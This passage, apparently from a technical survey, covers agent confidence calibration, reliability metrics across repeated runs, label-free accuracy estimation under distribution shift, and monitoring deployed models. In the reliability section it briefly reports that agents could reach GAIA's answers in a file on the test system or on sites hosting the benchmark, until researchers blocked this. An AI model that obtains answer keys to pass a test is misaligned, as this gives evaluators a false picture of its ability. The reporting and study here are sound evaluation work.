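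Methods for estimating confidence in a single answer, such as token probabilities and stated confidence, also work for a single step of an agent's run. But Lin and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step does not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence every time, and one wrong step ruins the task. The share of runs that succeed is 35% if errors are independent, 90% if all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one error.

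A supervisor needs a direct estimate of whether the run will succeed, checked at several points during the run. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging across checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

### Confidence halfway through a run

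In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues measured when an agent's confidence becomes informative. They gave five open-weight models search tools and hard research questions from three benchmarks. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

At the end of a run, an agent's stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and all measures based on token probabilities scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals in a trained classifier did not help. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

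The proposed explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence applies to a search they later drop. In one run, an agent was asked about a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and then for both together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches, even though the last one led to the right man. It had risen to 95% by the end of the run.

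On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, a detector that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found changes of direction in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

Steps after the last change of direction are also closer to the end of the run, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that changes of direction are the cause. Coding tasks provide some further support. Commands that alter files make it harder to change direction, and agents changed direction less often on a command-line benchmark. Halfway through those tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. But coding also differs from web research in other ways. For example, a failed command often returns an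 error message immediately.

### When to restart

Stopping runs based on low confidence at the halfway point would end many that would have succeeded. On average, 62 of every 100 research runs failed. If a supervisor stopped every run with confidence below 90% halfway through, about 93 of the 100 would stop, including about 33 that would have succeeded. The same threshold at the end would flag about 54 runs, of which 47 had failed.

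Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting the task if confidence is low. They compared two existing methods. One pauses the agent and has it reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, restarts the task and tells the agent its previous answer was probably wrong. For the same number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

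The threshold works even though the agents are overconfident. At the end of their runs, they reported an average confidence of 65% but succeeded less than 40% of the time. A user should therefore choose the threshold from past runs.

Restarting is safe for web research, because searching and reading change nothing, but riskier for an agent that has already paid a bill. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some current systems, an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

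Their own study suggests that signs of failure often appear early, even if the agent's confidence doesn't reflect them. They used a language model to trace the first error in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

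Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A separate monitor reading the record might have noticed the mistake and intervened. However, the study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms in successful ones.

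### Training confidence on final outcomes

Instead of waiting until the end, developers can train an agent to give better estimates earlier. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October, did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based household tasks. During training, the agent made six attempts at each task and stated a confidence *c* at every step. Each attempt's outcome *Y* (1 for success, 0 for failure) then served as the label for all its steps, which earned a reward of

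1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so it encourages honest estimates. Hathidara tried four versions, each with an extra term to control the spread of the confidence values.

Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of this improvement didn't require the agent to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054, at best only slightly better than this constant prediction.

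The first three steps are a fairer test, because the agent can't do well on them just by becoming less confident as a run gets longer. Training raised the AUROC on these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% came from successful attempts after training, compared with 49% before. Across all early steps, 20% came from successful attempts. The agent's success rate on the tasks hardly changed.

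### Telling a hard task from a bad attempt

These gains came mainly from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. Hathidara separated this from distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task, because a single AUROC mixes the two.

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task equally often, succeeding in 90% of attempts at the easy one and 10% of attempts at the hard one. It predicts a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the easy task and 10% for every attempt at the hard one. Over all attempts, the AUROC of these predictions is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

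When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same household task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version improved reliably. At the first step, the trained agent ranked tasks better than it had before training, but it ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance.

Hard tasks are easier to recognize than failing attempts. The task description is available from the start and is the same for every attempt, so the agent can learn which kinds of task it usually fails. Two attempts at the same task look alike at first, and the difference between them may depend on an action the agent hasn't yet chosen or a search result it hasn't yet seen. Training also makes task difficulty easier to learn. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence at every step of every attempt, and the group contains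 no example of a better attempt.

Early signs of a bad attempt may still exist in some settings. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the same training raised the AUROC within tasks by 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13) over the first three steps.

The distinction affects what a supervisor should do. If the agent nearly always fails a task, restarting wastes time and a person should take over. If it succeeds in half its attempts, a score that flags the bad ones would be valuable. The final AUROC of 0.85 for research agents was also calculated over runs on different questions, so it probably partly reflects the questions' difficulty. The restart experiment is better evidence that final confidence is useful, because restarting made the answers more accurate.

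### Measuring reliability across runs

Repeated runs show directly how dependable an agent is on a particular task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, defines twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, the variance of its outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the outcome consistency:

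1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

A success rate of 90% gives a consistency of (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A rate of 50% gives 0, and an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency is averaged over tasks, so agents with the same accuracy can have different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time has a consistency of 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use safely because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

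The researchers ran each task only five times, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. With *K* runs per task, chance adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the expected consistency score, where *p* is the task's true success rate. Over five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.20 on average instead of 0, and one with a rate of 90% scores 0.71 instead of 0.64.

The overall consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is the agent's accuracy when instructions are reworded, tools fail or data formats change, divided by its normal accuracy and capped at 1. For example, if rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, robustness to rewording is 0.9. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the confidence ratings the agent gives after each task. Overall reliability is the average of consistency,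 robustness and predictability.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They excluded another 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. If a task's answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as a failure, which makes the agent look overconfident.

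They conclude that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents' confidence became better calibrated, but on GAIA it did not become better at distinguishing successes from failures. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several became noticeably less accurate when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

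Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. These are four of the 15 agents:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | AUROC of confidence | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

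The most accurate agent's confidence was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. The least accurate agent was more consistent than GPT-5.5 because it repeatedly failed the same tasks.

GPT-5.5's average combines very different scores on the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives a consistency of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other, so a team can't assume that an agent dependable at one kind of work will be dependable at another.

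The newest models with results are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so these data can't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

The published scores also replace earlier ones that contained a mistake. The first formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test system or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to both before producing the final results.

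### Objections to a single reliability score

Reliability lags behind accuracy, but the apparent size of the gap depends partly on the scale. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. The gap is smaller when both are measured by how far they fall short of perfect. The most accurate agent's failure rate is 76% lower than the least accurate agent's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 52% smaller.

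In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress in reliability is not necessarily slow. If the trend they saw continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would matter less if accuracy became high enough, but they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences.

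The predictability score also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% scores about 0.95. Neither agent's estimates distinguish the runs that will fail from those that will succeed. The most accurate agent in the table scored 0.81 for predictability, and it would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% after every run.

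A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, objects to giving every dimension equal weight because a bank and a research assistant need different things from an agent. The reviewer also warns that if some measures rise and fall together, the total counts the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users may need different weights. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. They leave safety out of the total because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as a deleted database.

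Averaging can hide other weaknesses in the same way. An agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.50 for predictability has the same average as one that scores 0.80 for all three. A team that reviews only the runs in which the agent reports low confidence should prefer the second agent because it is more predictable.

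## Estimating accuracy after deployment without labels

Once a model is in use, the correct labels often arrive late or not at all. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a model's accuracy on a new batch of cases from the inputs, the model's outputs, and labelled cases from before deployment. These methods estimate average accuracy over the batch and can't show whether a particular prediction is right.

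### Why every method needs an assumption

When the invented hospital opened its new unit in June, the patients' records looked the same as before, but the model's accuracy dropped to 80%. A method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs would have had the same data, and so given the same accuracy estimate, whether or not the unit had opened. Because the true accuracy differed between the two cases, the estimate would have been wrong in at least one of them.

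In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy after a shift requires assumptions about the shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution P(*X*, *Y*) and the new P(*X*), the accuracy can be determined only if those assumptions allow just one possible new P(*Y*|*X*).

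The accuracy estimate also depends on the kind of shift. Suppose a warning sign is present in 80% of patients who need intensive care and 20% of those who don't, and a simple model predicts "yes" whenever it sees the sign. If 10% of patients need intensive care, the sign appears in 26% of records and the model is right 80% of the time. One winter the sign appears in 32% of records. Under label shift, 20% of patients now need intensive care, and accuracy is still 80%. Under covariate shift, patients with the sign have the same risk as before, and accuracy falls to 76%. The unlabeled records look identical in both cases. Importance weighting can give the right figure for either shift, but only if the team knows which shift occurred.

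Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that anyone who relies on a method's good record on past shifts is implicitly assuming that whatever made the method work will also hold for the next shift.

### Thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the new cases. It is correct if the model is calibrated on them, but distribution shift often makes models overconfident.

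Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy from the share of cases with confidence above a threshold, without treating the confidence scores as probabilities of being correct. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of labelled cases from before deployment. The threshold is set so that 10% of those cases fall below it. If 25% of the new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated error is 25% and the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method assumes only that the share of cases below the threshold continues to match the error rate, so those cases needn't be the ones the model gets wrong.

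Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the image shifts. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 consist of broad classes. "New kinds" means that the test images show varieties left out of training, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others.

| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
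|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, same kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The method did better than average confidence in every row, but with new kinds of object its errors were too large for most decisions.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the method works in a simple setting where a shortcut changes strength while another feature always determines the label. The method can fail when no feature is that reliable, as in the X-ray example. A model that uses both the marker and the clinical sign is 92% confident when they agree and 57% confident when they conflict. At the first hospital, they conflict on 35% of films and the model is wrong on 20%, so the threshold has to cut off four sevenths of the conflicting films (chosen at random,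 since they all have the same confidence). At the second hospital, they conflict on 55% of films, and four sevenths of that is 31%, so the estimated accuracy is 69%. Average confidence gives 73%, but the true accuracy is 40%. Both estimates fall much less than the true accuracy does because the relationship between the marker and the label has changed.

Confidence can also mislead when a model puts nearly everything in one class. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares scores that also measure how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. One such score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose a two-class model is 95% confident about every case. If it predicts each class half the time, the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If it always predicts the same class, the score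 is 0. Scores that combined confidence and spread generally tracked accuracy best, but they may do worse when the classes are very unequal in size. For example, even a perfect model would score low in a hospital where nearly everyone is healthy.

### Agreement between models

We can measure how often two models agree without labels, and for neural networks this agreement often indicates accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that, for many shifts, models' accuracies on old and new data lie close to a straight line. When this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of networks on old and new data also lie close to a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Both lines are plotted after applying Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal distribution.

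To use this, a team measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the old data and on the new data, and fits

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = *a* Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + *b*.

It then puts a network's old accuracy into the same formula to estimate its new accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a set of images collected later to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line has *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. For a network that was right on 95% of the old images, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The formula converts this to 1.205, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

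The best version of Baek and colleagues' method, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of about 2 percentage points or less on most shifts where the linear relationship held. The networks can be saved copies from different stages of one training run, which gave errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a new ImageNet test set.

Accuracy on old and new data doesn't always follow a line. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, networks with the same accuracy on old data differed widely on new data, and the accuracy estimates were off by 5.5 points on average. The average error on wildlife camera photographs was 5.0 points. Agreement between networks was also scattered on both datasets, so a team can detect this problem without labels. The slopes for accuracy and agreement matched only for neural networks, not for random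 forests or other classical models.

But the estimate can be wrong even when the line fits well. Like the members of an ensemble, networks that all rely on the X-ray marker would share their mistakes and still agree at the second hospital, so the estimated accuracy would stay near 80% while the true accuracy fell to 40%.

### Bounding the error with a model that disagrees

A team may want a figure that accuracy is unlikely to fall below, rather than a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², looks for the worst case that is still consistent with the old data. It trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the best critic disagrees only slightly more on the new data than on the old, large errors on the new data are less plausible.

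Let ε(*h*, *h′*) be the share of cases on which models *h* and *h′* disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(*h*, *h′*) = ε_new(*h*, *h′*) − ε_old(*h*, *h′*).

If *y** is the rule that gives the correct labels, a model's new error is exactly its old error plus Δ(*h*, *y**). Nobody knows *y** on the new data, so the method substitutes the critic and assumes that its discrepancy is at least as large as that of *y**. This is plausible because the critic is chosen to make the discrepancy large and the true labels are not. With *n* old cases and *m* new ones, the new error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

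old error + Δ(*h*, critic) + √((*n* + 4*m*) ln(1/δ)/(2*nm*)).

Suppose the old error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 4% of old cases and 24% of new ones. With 5,000 cases of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points, so the error on new cases is at most 10 + (24 − 4) + 4.8 = 34.8%. The critics are kept simple, usually linear functions of the network's features or logits, because an unrestricted critic could disagree with the model on every unfamiliar input and make the bound useless.

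When old and new data overlap, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the model on the same kind of input. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) address this problem by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An input that this classifier gives a 10% chance of being new counts a tenth as much towards the disagreement as one that is certain to be new. They assume that within the overlap the model makes no more errors on new data than on old.

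Their comparison covers a wide range of image shifts and one text dataset:

| Method | Average error, in points | Estimates no higher than true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% |
| Dis², critic uses features | 28.4 | 100% |
| Dis², critic uses logits | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD, critic uses features | 25.4 | 99% |
| ODD, critic uses logits | 11.9 | 93% |

An unbiased estimate would be too high about half the time. Thresholded confidence was too high 71% of the time, by an average of 8 points, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that such overestimates grow as accuracy falls. The bounds are much safer but much less precise. ODD makes them more precise, but a few more of them are invalid. The table leaves out networks trained to make old and new data look alike internally. On these networks, both methods had smaller average errors, but with logits only about three quarters of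 their bounds were valid, since this training can remove the differences that a critic relies on.

A bound can also be too optimistic because the search failed to find the best critic. A count of disagreements has no useful gradient for training, so these methods optimise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that maximising the existing substitutes may not maximise the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data. They propose a substitute without this flaw, which found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

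Even a perfect search, however, would give too low a bound for the X-ray model. The worst critic built from the marker and the sign uses only the sign. It disagrees with the model on 35% of films at the first hospital and 55% at the second. Leaving out the sampling term, the bound is the model's 20% error at the first hospital plus the 20-point rise in disagreement, or 40%, but the actual error is 60%. The bound fails because it assumes that one rule gives the correct labels at both hospitals, whereas the relation between the two features and the disease has changed.

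### The D3M monitor

Often a team only needs to know whether the model has become worse. A test called Detectron, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains new models to disagree with the deployed one on each batch of new data while still fitting the training data. It raises an alarm if the models disagree more than they do on batches that resemble the training data. The test requires keeping the training data, which privacy rules may forbid, and training new models for every check.

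D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replaces that training with sampling:

1. Train the model with a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a distribution over the logits for each input instead of a single set of logits.
2. Draw a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on. Sample a label for every case from the model's distribution, and record the share of labels that differ from the model's ordinary predictions. Repeat this 5,000 times and keep the highest share.
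3. Do the same for 1,000 familiar batches, which gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
4. After deployment, calculate the maximum rate for each new batch in the same way. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, the 90th percentile of the familiar rates.

The monitor raises an alarm when a batch's highest share exceeds the 90th percentile for familiar batches. If that limit is 24%, a new batch that reaches 34% triggers an alarm. About 10% of familiar batches will also trigger one, so a hospital that checked weekly could expect about five false alarms a year.

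Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that are known to make models less accurate: heart patients from hospitals in other places, CIFAR-10.1, and Camelyon17 images from a new hospital. The table shows the share of new batches that raised an alarm, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Cases per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 |
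| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

With 50 cases, Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the batches. A simpler test, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, detected 98% of the heart batches but only 4% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, where the new images look almost the same as the old ones.

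D3M's results for small batches vary a great deal between runs. With 50 heart patients per batch, one trained monitor might catch nearly every bad batch and another only a third of them, even though the two differ only in their random seeds. The averages also make D3M look better because they include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on new data like the training data, and because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well D3M detected the shifts it was tested on. A hospital can check the false-alarm rate before deployment, but it can't tune its monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

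They also used the records of more than 200,000 internal medicine patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records performed almost as well on each later half-year up to 2021, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while some other methods raised more. Another model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested on groups with growing shares of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance fell clearly once the share was large. D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives, and all the methods flagged the large shifts. The stronger argument for D3M in this setting is therefore that it rarely raises an alarm when changes are harmless.

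The theoretical guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches every model fitting the old data, and they assume that the correct labels follow the same rule as before. Even then, some harmful shifts don't raise the maximum disagreement, and the monitor can't reliably detect those however much new data it gets. The practical version depends on the model becoming less sure of its predictions, so it would miss errors made with full confidence. It would probably catch the X-ray failure, because the marker and sign conflict more often at the second hospital. On average, sampled labels would differ from the model's predictions on 27% of films, up from 20%. The practical version would not react to the hospital's new unit.

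### Adding a general-purpose model

All of these methods depend on models that learned from the same data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions from an outside model, either CLIP or SigLIP, which are general models that match images with text. The method, FRAP, first rescales the general model's probabilities so that they are about as confident as the deployed model's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and scores how well the deployed model's prediction matches the average. It sets a threshold on this score in the same way as thresholded confidence.

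Suppose the deployed model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. If CLIP gives the same probabilities, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If CLIP instead gives "dog" 70%, the weighted average of the two models' probabilities is 64% cat and 36% dog, and the score falls to 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 0.61. So two predictions that the deployed model makes with the same confidence can fall on different sides of the threshold.

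Across 18 sets of shifted images, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next best method and 8.5 for thresholded confidence. How it compared with other methods varied widely by dataset. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, its error was 2.1 points, compared with at least 7.0 for every earlier method, but on handwritten digits its error was 12.4, compared with 2.0 for plain average confidence.

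Li and colleagues also replaced the general model with random predictions, and the average error rose only to 8.1 points. Much of the method's accuracy therefore comes from the deployed model's own confidence and the threshold. The lowest average error, 5.7 points, came from SigLIP with its built-in scale. Using the rescaling step instead raised SigLIP's error to 7.3 points. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the general model. The method is still promising when the deployed model relies on shortcuts, because a general model that wasn't trained on the first hospital's films won't have learned to rely on their markers. But it may also have learned too little about X-rays to be useful.

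### Checking an estimate with a small labelled sample

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the direct way to measure accuracy on new data is to label some of it, but they consider this too expensive to do continually. However, checking an estimate takes far fewer labels than measuring accuracy precisely. Suppose a method estimates accuracy at 75%, and the team labels 200 randomly chosen new cases. If the model is right on 120, its accuracy is 60% with a margin of error of 7 points, and the team should discard the estimate. If the model is right on 148, the result is consistent with the estimate, and a sample this size could have exposed an error of about 7 points or more. Prediction-powered inference can then combine the labels with an automatic score for every case.

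For the X-ray model, 50 labelled films from the second hospital would be enough to show that the label-free estimates are too high. The model would classify about 20 of them correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 28% to 54%. That rules out the 73% estimated from average confidence, the 69% from thresholded confidence and the lower bound of 60%.

The sample has to be random and recent. A team can label extra cases whenever a monitor raises an alarm, and look for the cause if accuracy has dropped. It also needs to label some cases when there is no alarm, because a change like the hospital's new unit does not show up in the inputs.

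## Monitoring a deployed model and finding why it got worse

A random sample of labelled cases can show that a deployed model has become less accurate. To notice the drop early and find its cause, a team also needs records going back to the first day of use.

### What to log and how late the labels arrive

For each prediction, the log should contain the input exactly as the model received it, the output, the model version, the time, and what staff did in response. Many failures start in the data pipeline, the software that prepares the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses records of whether each table lookup succeeded, how old each value was, and which raw data it came from.

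Labels arrive some time after the predictions. The invented hospital learns within two days whether a patient needed intensive care, but a bank may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking an outcome that is known sooner. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, the team could measure how well its scores predict five-day survival. This can give an early warning, but it could miss a decline in how well the model predicts later deaths.

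The first labels to arrive can also be misleading. If a patient dies on day 3, the hospital knows the label that day, but it can't label anyone a survivor until day 30. All the labels for last week's patients are therefore deaths. The team can avoid this bias by including only patients whose 30 days are over.

### Tests for change in inputs and outputs

While labels are missing, teams usually compare recent inputs with those from a period when the model worked well. For a category, they compare its share in the two periods. For a number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the age at which the share of younger patients differs most between the periods. If 40% of patients used to be under 60 and now 25% are, the gap at age 60 is 15 percentage points.

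The same tests work on the model's outputs. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. An output test would detect a jump like this, but it couldn't show whether the extra alerts were wrong, because the remaining patients may have been sicker.

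Many detected shifts do no harm. Suppose the share of patients with no recorded weight rises from 5% to 6%, with 10,000 patients in each period. The difference is about three standard errors, so a test will probably flag it, but it hardly matters if the model barely uses weight. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a digit classifier on images they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Moving the image sideways looks the least harmful to a person, but it was the only change that consistently raised the error by more than the 10 percentage points they allowed.

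Harmless alarms use up engineers' attention. If a team tests 100 inputs every week at the 5% level, it can expect about 260 false alarms a year even when nothing changes. If there are also 20 real shifts, two of them harmful, fewer than 1% of the alarms indicate a harmful shift. An engineer who has investigated dozens of harmless alarms has good reason to check the next one less carefully. Leest and colleagues cite studies of practitioners in which such drift measures correlated only weakly with losses in performance.

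### Sequential tests with a fixed false-alarm rate

Label-free accuracy estimates and monitors such as D3M are designed to ignore harmless shifts, but a team that receives labels can test for harm directly. The team then has to account for repeated testing, because every test can raise a false alarm. If the hospital runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on each week's new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

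Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows a check after every labelled case. It adds the increase the team will tolerate to an upper bound on the old error rate, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the new error rate exceeds this total. The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously. If both bounds hold, an alarm can occur only when the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chance that one of the bounds fails.

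A monitor based on betting can run indefinitely and still limit the chance of a false alarm. The hospital's model was wrong for 8% of 1,000 test patients, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on its error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 15%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 after each error and by 16/17 after each correct prediction. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 40. At an error rate of 15%, the expected stake stays at 1, because 0.15 × 4/3 + 0.85 × 16/17 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40. Adding a 2.5% chance that the upper bound was wrong gives a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

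When the hospital's new unit raises the error rate to 20%, the stake reaches 40 after about 400 patients on average. At 30%, it would take about 85. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is also shorter when the shift is more harmful.

However, a long period of good performance slows detection. If the model had first run for 1,000 patients with an 8% error rate, the stake would have shrunk so much that detecting the rise to 20% would take about 4,000 patients instead of 400. One solution is to start a new test with every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This will eventually produce a false alarm, but on average only after at least 1/δ cases, where δ is each test's false-alarm probability.

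### How a model in use corrupts its own evaluation

Even labels that are complete and arrive on time can mislead once people act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, all of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent 60 from deteriorating, so only 40 of the 100 alarms look correct. If another 20 patients deteriorate without an alarm, the model seems to have flagged 40 of 60 cases (67%), when it actually flagged 100 of 120 (83%). If the treatment were more effective, the model would look even less accurate.

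A team that took these figures at face value might withdraw a model that saves lives, or retrain it on the new outcomes. Retraining would teach the model that patients with these warning signs usually do well. It would then stop flagging them, and doctors who relied on it might stop treating them in time.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on health records. As they increased the share of flagged patients who received treatment and the share of treatments that worked, the measured AUROC fell substantially, although the model's predictions had not changed.

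### Withheld alerts and causal adjustment

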